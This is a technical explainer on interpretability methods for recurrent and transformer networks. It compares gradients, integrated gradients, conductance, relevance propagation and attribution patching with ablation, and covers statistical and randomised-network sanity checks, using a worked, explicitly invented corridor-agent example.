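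A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all units at all time steps. In the language model with 1,300 units, ablating each unit at each step of a ten-word sentence, one at a time, would take 13,000 runs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates that gradients are about 30,000 times faster than separate interventions for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, a transformer, on a 100-token text. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible search would not test every head at every position.

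### Working backwards through time

The backward pass uses backpropagation through time, which also trains the network. This procedure treats the LSTM as a deep network with one copy of each layer per time step, where all copies of a layer share the same weights. The forward run stores every activity and gate value. The backward pass then starts at F and moves towards the beginning of the sequence, multiplying the derivatives along each route and adding up the products. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, while attribution uses those with respect to the activities.

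A stored value c_t can affect F by two routes. The forget gate carries it into the next stored value, and the output gate passes it on as h_t, which can affect the current output and all the gates and candidate values at the next step. For one unit:

∂F/∂c_t = f_(t+1) × ∂F/∂c_(t+1) + o_t (1 − tanh²(c_t)) × ∂F/∂h_t

Suppose f_(t+1) = 0.9, o_t = 0.5 and c_t = 1.7, and the backward pass has given ∂F/∂c_(t+1) = 2 and ∂F/∂h_t = 1. Then ∂F/∂c_t = 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.125 × 1 ≈ 1.86, and gradient times activity is 1.7 × 1.86 ≈ 3.2.

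### Derivatives that fade

The derivative of c_T with respect to c_t along the direct route through the cell state is the product of the forget gates in between. Over 20 steps, a forget gate of 0.9 gives a derivative of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, while one of 0.5 gives 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001, as in the earlier example of the vanishing gradient. Ranking units by the derivative alone therefore favours recent activity.

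A gradient that fades over many steps is sometimes correct, because the stored value may have faded too. If a unit stores 2 and writes nothing new for 20 steps, a forget gate of 0.9 leaves it with 0.24. The gradient of the final value with respect to the original is 0.12, and multiplying it by the original activity of 2 gives 0.24, which is exactly what erasing the original value would remove.

The derivative is misleading when the network preserves information in a way that shrinks small changes. For example, a simple recurrent unit with h_t = tanh(2h_(t−1)) has two stable values, about 0.96 and −0.96. Reversing its sign at the start reverses its sign 20 steps later, so the unit preserves its sign perfectly. But near either stable value, each step shrinks a small change to about 17% of its size, so the derivative over 20 steps is less than 10⁻¹⁵. An LSTM unit can behave similarly if its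 output feeds back into its own candidate value.

Trained LSTMs can depend on early inputs even when the derivatives of the output with respect to those inputs are very small. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) measured saliency, the absolute value of this derivative for each input. They measured it for inputs rather than units, but the derivative passes back through the same hidden states. The LSTM had to sort artificial examples into two classes. Each example had 100 features over 100 time steps, all random noise, with a block of features shifted up in one class and down in the other, so only that block distinguished the classes.

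When the block covered steps 30 to 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of examples correctly, but the overlap between its saliency and the input was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the block came at the end, accuracy was 100% and the overlap was 0.019. These overlaps are low partly because the measure depends on the scale of the saliency values and also counts the noise; the best network in the comparison reached only 0.124. An early block also gave 0.000, but accuracy was only 53.4%, so the LSTM had hardly learned to use the block. The middle block is better evidence because the LSTM must have used it to reach 98.6%.

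Ismail and colleagues found the same bias in an LSTM trained to identify the task a person was performing from brain scans. Each sequence contained a period of activity followed by rest. Models trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the features in the top tenth by the LSTM's saliency came from rest. Removing that top tenth reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the features that ranked highest in a modified network with direct access to earlier inputs reduced the original LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM's gradients had therefore given low ranks to some features that it used.

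Ismail and colleagues' explanation seems to overstate how fast the derivative shrinks. In their approximation, every step back multiplies it by the forget gate, the output gate and the slope of tanh. But a stored value passes from one cell state to the next without going through the output gate or tanh, so along this direct route those two factors apply only once, at the end. If the forget gate is 0.9, the output gate 0.5 and the cell state 1 throughout, the derivative along this route after 20 steps is 0.9²⁰ × 0.5 × 0.42 ≈ 0.026, whereas their formula gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Their experimental results don't depend on this formula.

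### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients can also fail within a single time step when a unit is saturated, meaning that small changes in its cell state c barely affect its output h, although large changes still can. Suppose a unit has c = 3 and a fully open output gate, so h = tanh(3) ≈ 0.995. The slope of tanh at 3 is only 0.0099, so gradient times activity is about 0.03. Setting c to 0 lowers h by 0.995, more than thirty times as much.

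Gates saturate too. The closer a unit pushes a gate to 0 or 1, the smaller the unit's gradient becomes, so gradients underestimate the effect of units that control gates. In the earlier invented example, syntax unit 1150 adds 4 to the sum inside a number unit's forget gate, which gives f = σ(4) ≈ 0.98. The slope of σ there is about 0.018, so the estimated contribution to the gate is 4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.07. Without unit 1150, the gate would fall to σ(0) = 0.5, so the unit's actual contribution is 0.48.

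Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the derivative along a path from a baseline activity a′ to the actual activity a:

score = (a − a′) × average of ∂F/∂a along the path

For the saturated tanh, the path runs from 0 to 3. If we divide it into five steps of 0.6 and take the slope in the middle of each, the calculation is:

| c | Slope of tanh | Slope × 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.915 | 0.549 |
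| 0.9 | 0.487 | 0.292 |
| 1.5 | 0.181 | 0.108 |
| 2.1 | 0.058 | 0.035 |
| 2.7 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

The last column adds up to 0.995, which matches the true effect. Most of it comes from the lower half of the path, where the unit is not saturated. But steps of this size can miss an abrupt change. In the feedback unit above, a path from 0 to 0.96 crosses the decisive region in about the first millionth of its length, so even 50 evenly spaced midpoints would give a score of almost zero.

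If only one unit moves along the path, integrated gradients is a slow way of computing what a single ablation measures directly. It saves time only when all units move together, because each step then gives a derivative for every unit, but the scores no longer measure the effect of ablating one unit alone. For example, if the redundant units A and B from the previous section both have activity 1 and F = min(A + B, 1), the derivative with respect to each is zero, so the plain gradient misses them just as single ablations do. If both rise together from 0 to 1, F grows until they reach 0.5 and then stays constant, so integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5, which here equals its Shapley value.

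### Conductance

Integrated gradients was originally a method for scoring inputs, such as words or pixels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended it to hidden units with a measure called conductance. The input moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image or word vectors of zero, to its actual value. The hidden activities change along with it, generally not in a straight line. The conductance of a unit y is:

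Cond(y) = ∫ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The original formula traced each input's contribution through the unit separately, and computing it scaled badly. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that the formula equals integrated gradients along the path the hidden layer takes. In practice, one can run the network on n inputs between the baseline and the actual one, multiply the derivative at each by the change in y since the previous input, and add up the products. This takes about n forward and n backward passes for all units together.

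Conductance also satisfies completeness, which means that in a feedforward network, the scores of all units in a layer add up to the difference in F between the actual input and the baseline. In an LSTM, the scores of the units at step t account only for the part of this difference that passes through the network's state at that step. The rest comes from inputs that arrive after step t, which also affect the final value of F.

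Conductance may not predict the effect of ablation better than the simple product of gradient and activity. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested both on an image network, using 100 photographs and the ten highest-scoring filters (groups of units that detect one pattern) for each. Gradient times activity had a correlation of 0.92 with the effect of ablating a filter, compared with 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activity alone. The researchers argue that ablating filters one at a time artificially favours the gradient, since it amounts to a gradient with a large step, but this objection matters little if the aim is to predict the effect of single ablations.

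Conductance was better than gradient times activity for finding filters that characterise a whole class of images. Over four sets of five classes, classifiers that used only five filters were right 68.9% of the time with filters selected by conductance and 56.9% with filters selected by gradient times activity. With 20 filters, the gap shrank to about three percentage points.

Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset to baseline activity the tenth of a layer's units that had changed most, and checked how well the sum of those units' scores predicted the result. In both layers they tested, integrated gradients was no more accurate than gradient times change in activity, and it took 564 seconds instead of 14. They warn that networks with more saturation could give a different result. DeepLIFT, which compares activities with a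 baseline but doesn't integrate, was more accurate than either and took 15 seconds.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, replaces derivatives with a rule for dividing up the output. It starts by giving the output a relevance equal to its own value, then works backwards. If unit i contributes z_ij to the sum z_j inside unit j, the most common rule gives it this part of j's relevance:

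R_(i←j) = R_j × z_ij / (z_j + ε)

The small number ε, which has the same sign as z_j, prevents division by zero. A function such as tanh passes relevance back unchanged, so the saturated unit with h = 0.995 gets a relevance of 0.995 instead of 0.03. Ismail and colleagues note an earlier proof that this rule is equivalent to backpropagation with a modified gradient. For tanh, the rule replaces the ordinary slope with tanh(c)/c, which at c = 3 is 0.33 instead of 0.0099. Computing the relevances takes about one forward and one backward pass.

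An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and the usual rule for these products assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In the first section's example, a unit keeps 1.8 of its old value and adds −0.1, so it stores 1.7. If this stored value has a relevance of 1, the old value gets 1.8/1.7 ≈ 1.06 and the new candidate gets −0.1/1.7 ≈ −0.06. These shares can become very large when the contributions nearly cancel.

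Ignoring the gates is a serious drawback for finding control units. Syntax unit 1150 seems to act mainly on the gates of the number units, so relevance would point to the units that store the number but not to the one that controls when they keep it. Relevance propagation is still used for transformers. Zhang and Wang, whose tests of gradients appear below, cite a 2025 variant called RelP as improving the search for circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour.

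### Attribution patching

To isolate one property, researchers often use activation patching, a form of resampling in which the replacement value comes from an input that differs only in that property. Attribution patching estimates the resulting change in F with the first-order formula:

score = (a(x′) − a(x)) × ∂F/∂a, with the derivative taken on input x

For an LSTM, x could be "the boy near the cars" and x′ "the boys near the cars". Their time steps match because they have the same number of words. If a unit outputs 0.9 for x and 0.3 for x′, and the derivative is 2, its score is (0.3 − 0.9) × 2 = −1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every unit at every time step.

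Nanda expects the estimate to work for small pieces of a network, such as the output of one attention head, and to fail for large ones, such as everything a transformer carries forward at one position. By the same reasoning, it should work better for single LSTM units than for whole layers. He considers missing a relevant unit worse than flagging an irrelevant one, because a later intervention can rule out the irrelevant one. In an early test, Syed, Rager and Conmy reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that a simple method based on the estimate beat all existing ways of finding circuits automatically.

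Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. One is saturation, which in transformers mostly affects attention. They recompute the saturated function exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. The equivalent for an LSTM would be to recompute a gate's value with and without a unit's contribution. In the example with unit 1150, this would capture the full drop from 0.98 to 0.5, but it would require extra calculation for every pair of unit and gate.

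The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a unit raises F by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through other units, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the total is estimated as 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the scores, which requires one extra backward pass per layer. They also average absolute values over different inputs, so that a unit with positive effects on some and negative effects on others doesn't appear unimportant.

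### How accurate are the estimates in practice?

Tests from 2026 found large errors in the estimates, but the most important components often stayed in the ranking. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimated and measured effects in 14 combinations of transformer and task. For five of these combinations, the table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

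| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature correction, one step | Curvature correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, choosing a name | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

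The correction adds the next term of the approximation, which for a single unit is half the second derivative times the square of the change in activity. Taking several smaller steps and correcting each one makes the estimate more accurate. In the saturated tanh example, setting c from 3 to 0 changes h by −0.995. The first-order estimate is −0.03, one corrected step gives −0.12, and five corrected steps give −0.98.

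For recalling facts, integrated gradients still had an error of 64% after ten steps, although with enough steps it should reproduce the measured effect of a single component exactly. Either F changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimate and the measurement differ in some other way.

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag estimates that may be wrong. They divide its size by that of the first-order estimate and treat a ratio above 0.3 as suspicious. The ratio in the tanh example is about 3, so the estimate would be flagged, even though one corrected step would not fix it. In Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

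Such errors can push an important unit down the ranking. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, although its measured effect was the seventh largest. The method still found 19 of the 20 most important heads in that task, so it would have worked quite well as a first search.

According to Zhang and Wang, the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the change, not from the curvature of the component itself. An LSTM researcher therefore can't rule out saturation just by checking that the unit is in the steep part of tanh. The correction needs two backward passes for each component, which seems to take more computation than measuring the effect directly with one forward pass.

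Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, later used exact measurements to correct the estimates instead. They observed that many errors on a single input have the same sign. They measured a small, varied sample of components exactly, shifted all other estimates by the sample's median error, and used the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

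The number of exact measurements needed varies widely between behaviours. In Gemma-2-9B, checking the largest estimates reduced the total error to 1% of the total effect after 32 measurements per layer for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for choosing a name and 5,664 for recalling a fact. Corrections learned on some inputs can also increase the error on others. Zhang and colleagues' corrections reduced the error in average effects over many inputs by 75% to 79% for factual recall in two models, but increased it by 52% for choosing a name in one of them.

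Attribution patching's estimates can also fail altogether. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero. Attribution patching predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative. None of these tests used an LSTM, so the method's accuracy on LSTMs has to be checked by comparing some of its estimates with real interventions.

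### Following grammatical number along its path

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, split the gradient into separate routes to show how a unit's influence reaches the output, which a score for the unit does not show. They used the same language model and sentence types as Lakretz and colleagues, so their results are a check on the number units by a different method.

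Their F was the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. As a baseline, they replaced the subject's word vector with the midpoint between the vectors for its singular and plural forms, such as "boy" and "boys". Integrated gradients from this baseline to the actual subject measure the influence of the subject's number alone. By the chain rule, that influence is a sum over all routes through the network, where each route contributes the product of the derivatives along it.

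There are 16 routes through whole gates and states when the verb directly follows the subject, 6,946 in sentences like "the boys near the car greet", and 41,561 when an adverb comes before the verb. The same kind of route had the largest positive influence in every sentence type. On this route, the subject's number enters the first layer through the candidate value g, passes through the cell state c and hidden state h, and enters the second layer through that layer's candidate value. It then stays in the second layer's cell state until the model predicts the verb.

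For singular subjects, this primary path carried 47% of the positive influence in the simplest sentences, 10% in those with a second noun, and 7% in those with an adverb as well. For plural subjects, it carried 33%, 5% and 3%. Even 3% is over a thousand times an equal share among all 41,561 paths. But in that case the other paths carry 97% of the positive influence, so these shares don't sufficiently support the claim that agreement is concentrated on one path.

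Lu and colleagues therefore tested the paths by letting the network compute some values normally and fixing the others at their averages over all examples. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs in sentences with a second noun, averaged over all combinations of singular and plural.

| What the network computes normally | Without adverb | With adverb |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 96 |
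| Everything except the subject's primary path | 51 | 55 |
| Everything except the second noun's primary path | 93 | 99 |
| Only the subject's primary path | 70 | 69 |
| Only the second noun's primary path | 48 | 50 |

To block a noun's path, the researchers fixed all the candidate values in both layers at that noun, 1,300 values in total. Blocking the subject's path reduced the model's accuracy to roughly chance. Blocking the second noun's path improved accuracy because that noun no longer interfered. In sentences with a singular subject, a plural second noun and no adverb, accuracy rose from 74% to 94%. The subject's path alone gave only about 70%, so the agreement mechanism needs more than this path. The experiment shows that grammatical number enters the memory through the candidate values rather than the gates, but it doesn't test any single unit.

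The second-layer part of the primary path can be divided into 650 routes, one for each unit. Units 776 and 988 consistently had the most influence. Lakretz and colleagues had already found the same pair by ablation. Because the two methods can fail in different ways, their agreement is good evidence that these units matter.

In the ablations, unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, but the gradient method gave both units high influence for either number. Lu and colleagues suggest that zero may not be a neutral value for these units. The methods' different baselines may explain the disagreement more specifically, since ablation sets a unit to zero while the gradient method starts from a neutral subject. If a neutral subject leaves unit 988 with a weak singular signal, changing the subject to a plural would remove that signal and favour the plural verb,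 so the unit would have influence. Zeroing the unit in a sentence with a plural subject would change little, because the unit would already be nearly inactive.

Lu and colleagues also conclude that these are the only important units when the verb directly follows the subject. This conclusion is too strong, because they looked for units only along the primary path, which carried less than half of the positive influence in those sentences. The short-range units that Lakretz and colleagues found also matter there. The gradient shows that the long-range units contribute to the answer in short sentences, while the ablation shows that the model can still answer correctly without either one.

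### Where the gradient stops in an agent

In a game-playing agent, a unit can also influence later actions by changing what happens in the game. Suppose a unit makes the agent move left at step 5, which brings an enemy into view at step 8, and the agent jumps at step 9. Backpropagation through time can trace the unit's effect on the jump through the LSTM's memory, but it usually cannot trace the effect through the game, because most game programs do not provide derivatives. The gradient therefore treats everything the agent saw as fixed, and could give this unit a score of zero for the jump.

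*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft that reports no statistics, proposes replacing the game with a neural network that simulates it. The simulator is trained to produce the next images from the agent's actions, while the agent's weights stay fixed. Because both networks are differentiable, a gradient can run from an action back through earlier views, earlier actions and the agent's hidden units. The method needs a good simulator, and by the draft's own account, its simulator made visible errors even in a simplified game with a black background. A simulator could also produce convincing images and still have inaccurate derivatives, because it is trained only to produce the right images. Ablating units in the real game avoids this problem, because the game itself determines what the agent sees after each changed action.

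## In what order should the methods be used, and how is a candidate unit checked?

A sensible search runs quick tests on many units before slower tests on a few. It tests whole layers first, then ranks single units by attribution, then ablates the top-ranked units. The resulting group is only a candidate, because a ranking of 1,300 units will always have some at the top, whether or not they drive the behaviour. The group should at least have a larger effect than random groups of the same size, on inputs not used in the search.

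### One search from start to finish

Suppose an agent faces the corridor task from the section on ablation, where a red or blue light at the entrance indicates which of two doors at the far end hides a reward. The agent has two LSTM layers of 650 units each, and the second layer receives its input only from the first. A researcher records 400 episodes, half with each colour, stops each one just before the agent chooses a door, and sets 200 aside for later.

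The search replays the other 200 episodes. When an episode is replayed, the agent sees the same images even if the researcher changes its units, so gradients and ablations both measure only effects that pass through the network. One pass is a single forward or backward run through one episode. The results are invented.

| Step | Correct door | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the intact agent | 98% | 200 |
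| Fix one layer's outputs at their means | 50% for either layer | 400 |
| Reset one layer's memory at every step | 97% for the first, 50% for the second | 400 |
| Score all 1,300 units by attribution | – | 400 |
| Ablate the 40 highest-scoring units | 52% | 200 |
| Restore the 40 in turn, to narrow the group to six | 53% with the six ablated | 8,000 |
| Keep only the six and fix all other units at their means | 50% | 200 |
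| Keep only the 40 | 94% | 200 |
| Keep the six plus one of the other 34, in turn | 91% with the best one | 6,800 |

Fixing the outputs of either layer forces the agent to guess, because information about the colour has to pass through both layers. The memory resets show that the second layer has to store the colour, while the first only has to pass it on.

To narrow the group down, the researcher starts with all 40 units ablated and restores the lowest-ranked one. The researcher leaves it restored if the agent still guesses, ablates it again if the agent clearly improves, and then tests the next unit in the same way. At the end, six units remain ablated, all in the second layer. Restoring any one of them brings back part of the behaviour, so they carry overlapping information, and ablating them one at a time might have had no visible effect.

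This procedure can discard units that the agent needs. Suppose a first-layer unit passes the colour on to the six. Restoring it while the six are still ablated has no effect, so the procedure drops it from the group. The reverse test reveals the mistake, because the agent can't find the door with the six units alone if they don't receive the colour. Adding the discarded units back one at a time identifies the missing one, which brings the group to seven.

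A failed reverse test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the gates of the seven units depend on the rest of the layer. Fixing 1,293 other units at their means could disrupt the seven even if they work well in the intact agent.

The search takes 16,800 passes, about 6% of the 260,000 needed to ablate every unit separately on the same episodes. It doesn't show that the seven units are the only group that can produce the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, and cites work on small networks in which many incompatible explanations passed tests of both accuracy and minimal size. The researcher could exclude the seven units and search again for another group that is sufficient on its own.

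### Do cheap scores predict what ablation does?

The search covers only the 40 top-ranked units, so it depends on the ranking. One precaution is to ablate 50 randomly chosen units one at a time and compare the effects with the units' scores. The ablations take 10,000 passes.

Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) made such a comparison for LSTMs in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, using scores that need no data. They took a single unit and its own weights out of a trained network and fed it two artificial signals, a step from 0 to 1 and a sine wave. They measured how far the unit's output moved after the step, how long it took to settle, and how strongly it swung in response to the sine wave. They then ablated each unit in networks of 128 units trained on four tasks.

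The agreement differed by task. In a network that forecast carbon dioxide levels and in one that classified handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels, ablating units with strong responses did more damage. In a network that forecast share prices, only the units with the most extreme responses stood out. In a network that classified the local structure of proteins, ablating any unit did about the same damage.

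Hasani and colleagues count the protein result as a success because they read the scores as predicting that all units contribute equally. Their own figures make this doubtful, because the scores varied far more in the protein network, where they predicted nothing, than in the carbon dioxide network. The swing in response to the sine wave was 0.68 ± 0.22 in the protein network and 0.27 ± 0.04 in the carbon dioxide network.

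The study also smoothed the ablation results over 23 neighbouring units in the ranking and gave no correlation coefficient, so it shows trends across groups of units, not how well a score predicts the effect of ablating a single unit. Isolating a unit from the rest of the network removes the signals that other units send to its gates. A number unit like those in Lakretz and colleagues' language model would lose the timing signals that seem to make it useful.

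Gradient scores have a mixed record on sequences too. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets with 50 features over 50 time steps, where they knew which values distinguished the two classes. They trained LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks, and scored every input value with gradients, integrated gradients and other methods. They then replaced the highest-scoring values with fresh noise from the original distribution. If the scores are right, this should lower accuracy faster than replacing values chosen at random.

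For LSTMs, Ismail and colleagues found no clear difference between the saliency scores and a random ranking. Across the architectures, the methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly all features within them. Ismail and colleagues therefore propose scoring time steps first, by masking each one and measuring how much the saliency map changes, and then scoring features only within the important steps. In a convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another, but it required much more computation.

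The benchmark scores inputs, not hidden units, so it doesn't show that gradients rank LSTM units badly. Redundancy also weakens the test, because in many of the datasets more than 35% of the values were informative, and a network could lose some that it used and still classify correctly. In the 2026 tests of attribution patching, the rankings kept most of the important components, but those tests used transformers. There is little direct evidence on how well gradients rank LSTM units, which is a good reason to run the 10,000 passes.

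### Checks on the candidate group

The first check is against random groups. The researcher draws 99 groups with one unit from the first layer and six from the second, and ablates each on the 200 episodes set aside earlier, which takes 19,800 passes. If k of the B random groups do at least as much damage as the candidates, the p-value is:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With B = 99 and k = 0, p is 0.01. If many random groups do as much damage when removed, the agent is sensitive to losing any seven units, and the candidates aren't special. The random units should also be about as active and as strongly connected as the candidates, or the comparison will favour the candidates whatever they compute.

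*Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lin, Huang and Richards, 2023) gives an example of candidate units failing a check. Agents with 128 recurrent units were trained, using 50 seeds, to judge which of two signals lasted longer and to remember a signal across a delay. Many units seemed to track time. Some were "time cells", whose average activity carries significant information about elapsed time, and some were "ramping cells", whose activity steadily rises or falls. But zeroing either type lowered performance by the same amount as zeroing random units.

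Because many units qualified, the random groups must have contained plenty of time cells and ramping cells, which makes a difference harder to detect. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. A decoder trained to read elapsed time from the units did equally well whether the agent chose correctly or wrongly, so the errors didn't come from losing track of time.

Testing the units on new episodes also shows whether the search picked up chance features of the episodes it used. It did if the seven units matter in the first 200 episodes but not in the other 200. A stricter test changes something irrelevant, such as the length of the corridor.

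A more demanding check is to predict how the agent will behave when the units are set to a chosen value, and then to set them. Suppose the six storage units each hold about 1.5 after a red light and −1.5 after a blue one. Suppose also that the red door's score minus the blue door's is 3 after red and −3 after blue. If the six units carry the colour, setting them to −1.5 after a red light should bring the difference to about −3 and send the agent to the blue door. If the response is roughly linear, setting them to 0 should bring the difference to about 0, so that the agent favours neither door. In both cases the agent should dodge obstacles as well as before.

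If the agent becomes erratic instead of choosing the other door, the earlier ablation may just have disrupted it. If it chooses the other door but also starts hitting obstacles, the units do more than their label describes. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes an experiment on image classifiers in which ablating a unit selective for one class impaired accuracy on particular classes, but not always on that one. Accuracy on other classes often rose, so the damage didn't show in the overall score.

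The effect of setting a unit to a chosen value can depend on context. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) manipulated units in a network that generates images and found that the network enforces relationships between the kinds of object in a scene. A prediction for the corridor agent should therefore specify when the change will matter. For example, setting the six units before the light appears should have no effect, because the light will overwrite them.

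To test how general the finding is, the researcher trains several more agents with different random seeds and looks for units with matching activity, as described earlier. If there are none, the finding holds only for the first agent.

### How many useless units pass by luck?

Instead of testing one group, a researcher might test all 1,300 units separately and accept every unit with p below 0.05. If no unit has any effect, about 1,300 × 0.05 = 65 will still pass. If 20 units do have an effect and the test finds them all, about 64 units with no effect will also pass, so about three quarters of the accepted units will be false positives.

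*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a well-known case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,300 units, the threshold becomes 0.05/1,300 ≈ 0.000038, which keeps the chance of any false find at or below 5%. But a p-value from B random draws can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so no unit can meet this threshold with fewer than about 26,000 draws. If each draw is an ablation on 200 episodes, that comes to 5.2 million passes, twenty times as many as ablating every unit once.

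Other ways to correct for the number of tests take less computation. To test selectivity, the researcher can shuffle the colour labels of the recorded episodes, which requires no new passes, and record the highest score among the 1,300 units after each shuffle. A thousand shuffles are enough. A unit whose real score exceeds 95% of these maxima passes a test that already corrects for all 1,300 units.

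For ablation, the main safeguard against chance findings is the use of separate episodes for search and testing. Only seven units reach the test episodes, however many the search examined. Testing them separately requires a threshold of 0.05/7 ≈ 0.007 and about 140 draws. Testing them as one group requires only about 20 draws and is also the better test here, because six of the seven can partly replace one another.

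### What randomised networks can rule out

These corrections account for chance patterns in the data, but they don't show whether a method would give the same answer for a network that had learned nothing.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of methods that highlight the important parts of an image. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. If the highlighted regions stay the same, they can't explain what the original network learned.

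Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which is not trained.

After randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still looked like the original image. Ranking the scores by absolute value gave a similar order to before, but the ranking of signed scores almost immediately stopped correlating with the earlier one. Both methods multiply by the input, so a bright pixel can get a large score whatever the gradient is.

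The same could happen with hidden units. If one unit outputs 0.9 and another 0.01, gradient times activity will rank the first higher unless the second's gradient is more than 90 times as large. To check the corridor agent's ranking, the researcher can randomise the weights between the LSTM and the actions and recompute the scores, which takes another 400 passes. If the same 40 units still rank highest, the ranking mostly reflects how active they are.

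*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that a method can fail these tests on one task and pass them on another. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Passing shows only that a method's scores depend on the weights, not that the scores are correct.

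Selectivity has a similar problem, because untrained networks also contain selective units. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights of an image network and found units tuned to the number of dots in a picture. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that random networks also contain units selective for whole objects in 39 of 1,000 classes, with scrambled images as a control.

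A unit with random weights can show a significant difference between two kinds of input because it computes some arbitrary function of its input, and the average of that function will almost never be exactly equal for both kinds. Suppose the unit's average activity differs by 0.02 between red and blue episodes, and its activity has a standard deviation of 0.2. With 5,000 episodes of each colour, the standard error of the difference is 0.004, so the difference is five standard errors. The difference is real and would remain significant after correction for 1,300 tests, but it has nothing to do with training.

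Almost every unit in Lin and colleagues' untrained networks qualified as a time cell, because a unit's activity only has to change consistently during the delay, and this happens in a recurrent network without training. Ramping cells appeared only after training, but removing them did no more harm than removing random units. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can therefore show that training produced a kind of selectivity, but not that the trained network relies on it.

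Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in a newer method, the sparse autoencoder, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In the larger models, features from randomised transformers often scored about as well as those from trained ones.

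The features did differ in kind. In the randomised models, most responded to one or a few tokens (words or pieces of words), while in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found a similar shift in an image network, whose units corresponded to simple properties such as colour before training and to image labels afterwards.

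Probes need the same control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports results for sentiment probes trained on BERT, a pretrained language model, and on 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies, although the later layers trended that way. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so a probe can probably learn by itself to pick out words like "terrible". For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies.

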